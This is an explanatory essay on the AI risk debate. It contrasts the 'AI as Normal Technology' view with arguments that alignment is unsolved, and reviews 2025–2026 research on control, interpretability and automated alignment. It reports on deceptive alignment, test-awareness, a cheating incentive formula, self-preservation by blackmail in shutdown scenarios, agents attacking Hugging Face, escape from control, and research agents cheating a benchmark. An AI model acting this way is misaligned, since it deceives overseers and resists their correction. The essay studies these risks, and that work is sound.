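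Adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors, left everything else where it was, and gained little. The gains came once they realized they could send power wherever they needed it and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to hire and train workers differently. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

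The need for safety further slows the development and use of AI. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but they can't safely learn by crashing, and the process took engineers more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had reason to be cautious, since one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases on real wards.

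In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan reported his team's finding that accuracy rose steeply across models that three leading companies released over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He gave the example of an agent that scores 70% on a test. If it succeeds every time on the same 70 tasks in 100, a company can hand it those tasks. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, somebody has to check everything it does.

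Narayanan and Kapoor treat software engineering as the test case, because AI is most capable there and programmers have adopted it fastest. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they argued that there was already enough evidence to reject the idea that a sufficiently capable AI will cause mass layoffs. Narayanan told Mounk that AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into roughly equal thirds: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing the result and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the writing instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so an engineer would get only 1.5 times as much done.

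That limit holds only while AI doesn't take over the other two-thirds. Mounk asked what would prevent that in three, five or ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around AI from the start. Narayanan answered that a person must be accountable for the work. That is a good reason to expect banks and hospitals to keep people involved, but it applies less to a small company willing to take the risk.

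### Control without perfect alignment

In the usual account of how people lose control of AI, more capable systems gain more power, and sufficiently powerful systems then escape control. Many people who worry about this doubt that anyone can stop AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining that power.

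Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think it matters more than intelligence. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so each improvement also makes the people who use it more powerful. They concede that a human partner now adds almost nothing to a chess computer, but they attribute this to speed of calculation, which they think matters in few real jobs.

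Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about AI have too narrow an idea of control. Relying on perfect alignment would leave every safety decision to the machine. At the other extreme, a person could approve each of its actions, but that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose to a competitor that skipped the step. Engineers have many options in between. They can audit a system before they release it and monitor it afterwards. They can give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, install a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses a limit, or have simpler and more trustworthy programs check its work. Alignment is also a weak defence against criminals, since a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more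 effort into email filters, secure infrastructure and a society that can absorb shocks.

"AI as Normal Technology" responds to the fear of a badly aligned AI by arguing that nobody gives a machine great power right away. It uses the example of a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order too literally, it would ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would withdraw it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

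Having AI systems earn trust in small jobs before they are given large ones works well against a machine that misunderstands its orders, but much less well against one that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it. But developers still understand little of those workings. A deceptive system's behaviour in small jobs also wouldn't reveal how it would act in large ones, so the controls would have to work without that evidence.

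### Why the same news confirms both views

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that they and the people who expect superintelligence soon have different worldviews, each a set of assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence that support one another. They think combining the two worldviews produces an incoherent position. They also conclude that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

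Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many users that summer. The two were not pleased. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept rising fast, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their view. They think a product launch is about equally likely whether their view is right or wrong.

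Narayanan and Kapoor accept the same figures as their opponents but interpret them differently. They count a technology as diffused only when people reorganise their work around it, not when they gain access to it. They therefore see ChatGPT's first 100 million users, gained in about two months, as curious people trying a much-discussed free app, while many others take that growth as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

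They have a point about product launches, but a view that fits any rate of progress in the laboratory is hard to test. They say their thesis sounds almost tautological to people who share it. However, they accepted in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan said in his July keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind.

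### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects such a change within two to ten years. Its 2025 response to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and his colleagues, disputes six of the essay's theses. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they felt that Alexander mostly talked past them, but they have answered the most important objections.

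Alexander and his colleagues think the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so slow hospitals and courts are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. They cite a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their hospital, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Companies also do not always test carefully. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after a hasty update, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that "using AI" includes a lot of routine work. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. They are right to ask what people use AI for,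 but Grok is still a good counterexample to the idea that companies won't release a system until it has proved reliable.

In their reply, Alexander and his colleagues address the limits on how fast AI can advance by asking why self-driving cars needed two decades when some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. They conclude that today's AI learns inefficiently from examples, and see no reason why future AI should. Narayanan and Kapoor think better learning would not remove the limits outside the AI itself. A new cancer drug may need trials on thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer. Narayanan added in July that AI was still much better at tasks whose results someone can check than at creative work, but said his explanations for this gap were hypotheses that still needed testing.

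Their sharpest disagreement is about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can rank intelligence on a single scale, and that AI alone will not clearly outperform people who work with AI. Alexander and his colleagues answer that size is hard to define too, since a long thin snake is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another, yet a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. They see no reason why the best human performance should be the best possible. Narayanan counters that chaos makes it impossible for any intelligence to predict the weather exactly a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits, and that people are already close to them.

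One test of this is the essay's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. The forecasting site Metaculus has since compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on a range of questions. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By the summer of 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The prediction has not failed yet. If people are near the limit, AI systems should now stay about level with them. If the systems pull clearly ahead over the next few rounds, Narayanan and Kapoor will have lost one of their best examples.

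Alexander and his colleagues accept control as a temporary measure for systems about as capable as people. For more capable systems, they compare it to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A password stops ordinary thieves but not a determined state. Spy agencies know this, so they work hard to check that their own agents are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. Narayanan's closest answer, in the July keynote, is that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were perfectly aligned, so people should refuse to build it. That is a good reason to refuse, but it won't stop a company that expects its competitors to go ahead.

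The dispute is partly over the word "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could show this. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements settled the question. They say nobody can settle the chance of nuclear war this way, and they class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid. Alexander and his colleagues reply that forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well: the middle half of Metaculus estimates for a war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. They also fear that policymakers will take "speculative" to mean "safe to ignore", as many did in early 2020, when people dismissed the risk of a COVID pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The asteroid example supports Alexander and his colleagues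 better than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because astronomers facing a 2% risk kept measuring until they knew whether it would hit.

The last thesis they attack is that there is no point in preparing for whatever comes after the world the essay describes. They point to climate change and antibiotic resistance, where people now wish earlier generations had started sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor have never said when that later world would arrive, though in July Narayanan expected the reorganisation of work to take "a couple of decades", well within the lifetime of today's children. The two groups are closer on practical measures than their titles suggest. Both want more openness from companies about their systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports, and Alexander's team called the Princeton pair "75% allies". In November 2025 they published a joint statement in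 Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, one side still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the other expected gradual growth.

### Adoption and jobs in 2026

The essay relied on a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours on it. Newer figures show wider use, though it is still far from universal. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, but the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

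The economic effects are smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. This is mostly companies' spending on preparing to supply AI, rather than extra output from people who use it. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this four years after the launch of ChatGPT.

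Studies of young workers are more mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they saw no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. Something other than AI must explain at least part of the Canadian fall. But if the American gap is due to AI, some beginners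 felt its effects within a few years, even though the wider economy had barely changed.

These figures are weak evidence about the AI companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI could automate all of their research without visibly moving the Census figure, because they are two firms among millions. Most of the things that slow adoption in a hospital or a bank are also weaker at the AI companies. Their staff are expert users who get new models first, few regulations apply, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than killing a patient. Alexander and his colleagues therefore care much more about adoption by the laboratories, the government and the armed forces than by ordinary firms. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay. Amodei's claim that AI already does much to speed up its own development is about the laboratories, so slow adoption by insurers is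 not evidence against it.

Narayanan replies that success in the laboratory would not put everyone out of work. Companies would still need to make their products reliable, customers would still need to learn to use them, and medical trials would still take years. This argument is convincing about jobs and cures, which depend on many people cooperating, but less so about harm, because a cyberattack doesn't require customers or medical trials.

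Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that the risks of AI arise when companies deploy it, not while they develop it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that an agent able to reach another company's computers is in effect already deployed, and that a better sandbox is the sort of ordinary engineering they recommend. But then the controls have to work inside the laboratories before any product exists, and slow adoption of AI elsewhere gives the laboratories' engineers no extra time.

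## The case that AI safety is a serious unsolved problem

Slow adoption outside the laboratories would matter less if the engineers inside them already knew how to control a system much more capable than people. Hubinger, Christiano and many of their colleagues say that nobody knows how. Their reasons differ in detail, but most versions of the argument have six premises, some much firmer than others:

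1. Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people. (Observed.)
2. A system's goals come out of its training, and nobody writes them in. (Observed.)
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. (Inferred, mostly from theory.)
4. A capable system with the wrong goals may behave well until it no longer has to. (Inferred, though researchers have observed parts of it.)
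5. Some failures would allow no second try. (Closer to a guess.)
6. Competition discourages companies from waiting until they know how to avoid such a failure. (Observed.)

If all six hold, somebody may well build a system that pursues ends nobody intended and that nobody can stop.

### From training to loss of control

AI companies are trying to build the technology that people fear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's reasons for doubting Anthropic's caution, which include deals for $500 billion of computing power and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. The companies may not succeed, and LeCun, for one, thinks language models won't produce the technology.

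Developers make every leading model by training it. Language models are "grown, not built", as Scott Alexander puts it in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A large model consists of up to trillions of numbers. Developers feed it examples, score its outputs, and let a program adjust the numbers slightly so that better-scoring outputs become more likely. None of the numbers is labelled as a goal. Christiano gave an example of how little anyone can learn from reading them in *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post about why he was returning to lead the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He can give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a batch of randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but he can't predict that number by studying how the model works.

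People who worry about AI risk often compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, and one result was the human sex drive, which served that purpose well until people invented condoms. A trained system might likewise pursue a stand-in for what its developers wanted, and the difference might affect its behaviour only in circumstances that never arose in training. The comparison is loose, because evolution had no engineers watching the result and trying again, but it does show that strong selection for one thing can produce a creature that pursues something else.

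Russell's coffee-fetching robot has already illustrated why a system might resist shutdown, and Thorstad's criticisms have shown how little anyone has proved about the goals that training actually produces. Christiano has a version that needs no lasting goal at all. Suppose a system tries only to score well on the task in front of it, and cheating would gain it 1 point if nobody noticed but cost it 9 points if somebody did. Cheating then pays whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. If the developers raise the penalty to 99 points, it pays whenever the chance is below 1%. With a gain of *g* and a penalty of *L*, the threshold is

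$$\frac{g}{g+L}$$

which shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero. A capable system can also lower the chance of detection by hiding what it has done or, in the extreme case, by stopping people from looking. Christiano thinks a powerful enough system might escape human control for exactly this reason, as a way to cheat without paying for it. Developers would try to regain control and retrain the system, which gives it a reason to prevent that as well.

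AI systems already cheat on tasks. The claim that they would go on to escape control is an inference, and it assumes that training has taught them to avoid penalties rather than to avoid cheating. Christiano himself isn't sure that more of today's training would make systems pursue reward so thoroughly.

He finds a system with an ambitious long-term goal more worrying, partly because it might look better. A system whose goal was to be used as widely as possible by companies would do whatever made it seem well aligned. If training happened to produce such a goal, the tests would reward it, and further training might make the system cleverer without changing the goal.

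Nobody has seen a system carry out such a plan, but researchers have seen models notice that they are being tested. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Google DeepMind, described one case in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0%, the best possible score, on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but it had realised it was in a test. That doesn't mean it would have behaved badly otherwise. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that models which reasoned a lot about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model's awareness of a test makes the result harder to interpret, but doesn't necessarily make the model look better than it is.

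On this argument, AI differs most from ordinary engineering because a failure could be irreversible. Steam boilers exploded for much of the nineteenth century while engineers learned to build safe ones. If an AI system permanently escaped control, its makers would learn what they had done wrong but could not use the lesson. Soares argued in a 2022 post that this could happen with little warning. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to almost everything but its good behaviour does not. Christiano expects a smoother path. He thinks a model that tries to take over the US government need not differ in any surprising way from one that hacks Hugging Face for reward, except in being much smarter.

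If he is right, there will be warnings, and July's attack was one of them. That weakens the claim that there is only one chance, but the last step could still be irreversible. We can only guess how capable a system would have to be before people could not regain control. The answer depends heavily on the obstacle RAND identified, which is that machines still need human maintainers.

The most recent evidence concerns competition. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz explained that the company's rewritten safety policy now separates what it will do alone from what it would like every company to be required to do. Still, on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back the main training of its next model for at least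 six weeks to work on safety and security. According to Dima (2026), in the Romanian news report *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, the company considers this a sacrifice because the leading American developers are often only months apart. The delay probably won't help much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

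### Catastrophe as the expected result, or as a serious chance

Yudkowsky and Soares think the premises are strong enough to make catastrophe the expected result. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone will die. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Soares, calls their book "unequivocal". They argue that a superintelligence would not need to hate people to kill them. In their view, few of the goals that training might produce would be best served by a world full of living people, and a superintelligence would have its own uses for the matter and energy that people depend on. They compare aligning it to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent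 looks for the one case the designer forgot. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt.

Being nearly certain of the conclusion requires being nearly certain of every premise, and the premises are not that secure. The point about goals has the weakness Thorstad found in the power-seeking theorems. Hubinger's assessment of current models is also hard to reconcile with the book's picture. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He wrote that choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus would settle on after long reflection and those of an average person would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a weak system's good behaviour predicts little about a strong one's, but that doesn't make bad behaviour in the strong one nearly certain.

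Bengio, Hinton and many others say only that the chance is too high to ignore. Someone can hold this view while giving several of the premises no better than even odds. Christiano, for example, puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%. He gives a similar chance of an AI takeover, though he calls the match partly a coincidence. Companies could fail by applying good methods carelessly, and if today's methods did break down, someone might still find better ones in time.

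The safety researcher David Dalrymple is more hopeful, partly because current models are better aligned than he expected, but the low end of his range for existential risk is 5%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* points out that a 5% chance of extinction would exceed some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined.

Refuting the book therefore does not refute Christiano or Dalrymple. Marcus's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares tell a weak story about how everyone would die is a good reason to doubt that this is nearly certain, but a much weaker reason to lower a 5% estimate to a figure that anyone could disregard. A 5% chance is a strong reason for research and inspection, but a worldwide halt needs a further argument about what would be lost and whether the halt would work.

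### What a solution would have to show

AI safety can be unsolved even though developers can mostly get today's models to behave. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty devised by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and then the Apollo programme in between. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, he would put the problem around the steam engine and expect to succeed. But he worries about overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers.

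Christiano gave a more precise definition when a reader asked how he could expect existing methods to scale when today's systems are already misaligned. He said that methods break down when they "cannot be used to get competitive work out of an AI system" without the system taking over. A solution, then, is a method that gets useful work out of a system more capable than people, keeps it under control, and costs little enough that companies will use it.

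It is also hard to show that a method does this. Good test results are not enough, because developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, and the situations that matter most are those in which it could misbehave without being caught. OpenAI wrote that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Anthropic also limited its own reassurances three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, when it amended the text to make clear that some passages covered only failures like those it had already found in that model, and "not all future alignment risks".

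### How far current methods reach

One of the best-documented successes concerns blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model played an assistant inside a fictional company, discovered that someone was about to shut it down, and had the means to blackmail that person. Models from several companies sometimes did so. The scenario was partly designed for effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team who said the purpose was to have results "visceral enough to land with people". The test still exposed a failure that researchers could try to fix.

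Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried to correct this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation. Across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

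A set of quite different examples, in which the *user* had the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, then did equally well at one twenty-eighth the size. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered too. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through a later stage of training.

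The team had found a failure and its likely cause, which was that Claude's earlier safety training was almost entirely chat and included very little tool use. Their fix also generalized well beyond the examples they used. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this sort of progress. But Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable, and they call aligning superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

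OpenAI got less encouraging results from a related technique, training a model partway through its development on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects tended to disappear after later training that taught the model to reason. On more realistic tests, the model scored about the same whichever kind of document it had read. The two companies used different models and documents, so neither result disproves the other. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

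### Looking inside, and letting AI do the research

If behaviour can mislead, developers could try to look inside the model. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but over the past year it has turned to research likely to help within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar change by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey's team changed direction partly because developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before answering, and this may stop working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

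The newer tools have had mixed results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal state in plain language and another to reconstruct that state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The method also helped AI auditors find the hidden fault in a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

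Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools that read the model's internal state did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons can help an auditor. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

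AI may be able to do much of the remaining research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the scores. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed, so raising a model's honest answers from 40% to 88% would score 80%. Each fault had several benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them.

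The best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for reward hacking. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic also described a separate trial in which the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to close 65% of the gap in an early version of Opus 4.8. The released Opus 4.8, after the company's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

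A monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the agents. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. They did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks.

The agents could make such fast progress because every fault in the study had a benchmark. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, came closer to the central difficulty. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, to stand in for people supervising something cleverer than themselves. Anthropic reported that the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having the right answers, for about $18,000. But the researchers had the right answers and used them to score each attempt, and people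 supervising a superhuman system may not have any to check against.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could go wrong even if none of the AIs doing it is trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research, such as judging whether a set of experiments justifies releasing a system, has no clear standard of success. AI agents could make mistakes in such work that people can't spot, and so produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers using other AIs to help people check the work. He doubts how far that can go, since it seems hard to help ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

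Chen and colleagues accept this distinction and chose their tasks to avoid the danger. Their study is good evidence that AI can speed up the measurable part of alignment, but it makes little progress on the rest.

### Whether there is a definite problem to solve

A more basic objection is that AI safety may be only a worry and not a definite problem, because nobody can describe the machine whose alignment is supposed to be unsolved. By contrast, a mathematician who works on an open conjecture can state it, and other mathematicians will recognise a proof. Researchers also don't agree on what the hard part of alignment is. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay by someone who thinks most safety research misses the hard part, begins by conceding that they disagree.

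The history of the subject partly supports the objector. Before language models, writers on AI risk worried about how anyone could put human values into computer code, and imagined machines that caused disasters by following orders too literally. Modern models learn from text what people usually mean, so nobody had to write the values down. Yudkowsky and others reply that they were always worried about whether a machine would act on human values, not whether it would know them. That reply is fair, but learning from text has still removed a good part of the original difficulty.

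Ordinary research may solve more of the problem. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, which makes networks far easier to understand than most researchers had thought. An OpenAI employee hoped that alignment could now become a "normal science". Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work important but saw no sign that anyone would soon solve alignment. Amodei also believes in ordinary progress, and in the essay announcing the six-week delay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small".

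Christiano's definition answers part of the objection. It describes what a method achieves, not how the machine works inside, so people can recognise failure without knowing the machine's design. He also thinks the machine is less mysterious than the objector supposes. In 2016 he guessed that powerful AI might consist of a large neural network with some memory and attention, trained partly by trial and error, and he considers that a good description of AI in 2026. He expects AI to change even less between now and broadly superhuman systems. His guess was broad enough to fit many possible systems, and he is judging his own forecast, but he did identify the approach the industry later used.

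The hope that the problem will disappear in practice depends on people being able to see failures. Engineers fixed the blackmail because a test revealed it. A system that behaves well only while somebody is watching could get the same test results as a safe one, so developers might believe the problem had disappeared when it hadn't. This is the best reason to treat alignment differently from other engineering, but it applies only to the extent that systems really do behave this way. Christiano adds that if today's methods fail, people will probably have months or years to find new ones, not decades, and will spend much of that time on emergencies, so he would rather start on the alternatives now.

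Christiano's own alternative also shows that researchers can state at least part of the problem precisely. The Alignment Research Center wants to predict what a model will do by analysing its workings instead of running it, much as a physicist can work out why billiard balls tend to gather on one side of a table. If that worked, developers could calculate whether a model would keep telling the truth once it believed its training was over. The approach can work only if explaining a model's behaviour is not much harder than training the model, which Christiano considers less likely than not. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the researchers will know within 6 to 12 months.

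## Where the two sides actually disagree

LeCun and Christiano both know about the Hugging Face attack, but only Christiano treats it as a warning. Two people can differ like this because they disagree about the facts, expect different outcomes, have different ideas about how AI works, or hold different values. The reason matters because better data can settle a dispute about facts but not one about values. Researchers have looked for the source of the disagreement by analysing public statements, having opponents argue for two months, and surveying experts.

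### Sorting the premises that clash

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The interviews typically last two or three hours and often feature AI researchers. Two language models independently extracted each guest's arguments, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models split every argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. Speakers often leave a premise unsaid, so the models supplied any that an argument needed. About three-quarters of the conclusions were missing at least one premise.

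On extinction, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as conclusions that one person could not consistently believe together. The figure was only 37% for AI and jobs and 26% for AI and human relationships, where opponents were often talking about different things.

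In the pairs that contradicted each other, the models looked for the premises that clashed. They marked a clash as a root if it did not depend on any other clash. Common types of premise will produce more clashes by chance, so the table also gives each type's share of all premises.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
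| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The two sides mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do. Compared with what chance would predict, they disagree about half as often on present facts and more than twice as often on forecasts.

People may not state the values they take for granted, but the models filled in unstated values and identified disagreements about values where one would expect them. On AI and human relationships, values accounted for about 30% of the roots. Values still matter on extinction, despite the low figure, because two people who both think extinction unacceptable may accept very different risks of it.

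### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared on separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually and inventing countermeasures. Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, concluded that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in the long run, much like building a perpetual motion machine.

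LeCun argued that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He expects engineers to first build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they make them smarter, much as they made turbojets safe by refining them over decades. He also argued that because many groups will have AI, people can use good systems against any that go rogue, and that countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough.

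Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of AI would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, which nobody has achieved. A system that can modify itself could store parts of its code where its makers can't check. People can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction.

The models found seven clashes between these arguments and marked three as roots:

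- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (A forecast.)
- Could good AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people recover from a failure? (Cause and effect.)
- Does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to a danger that allows no second chance? (A present fact.)

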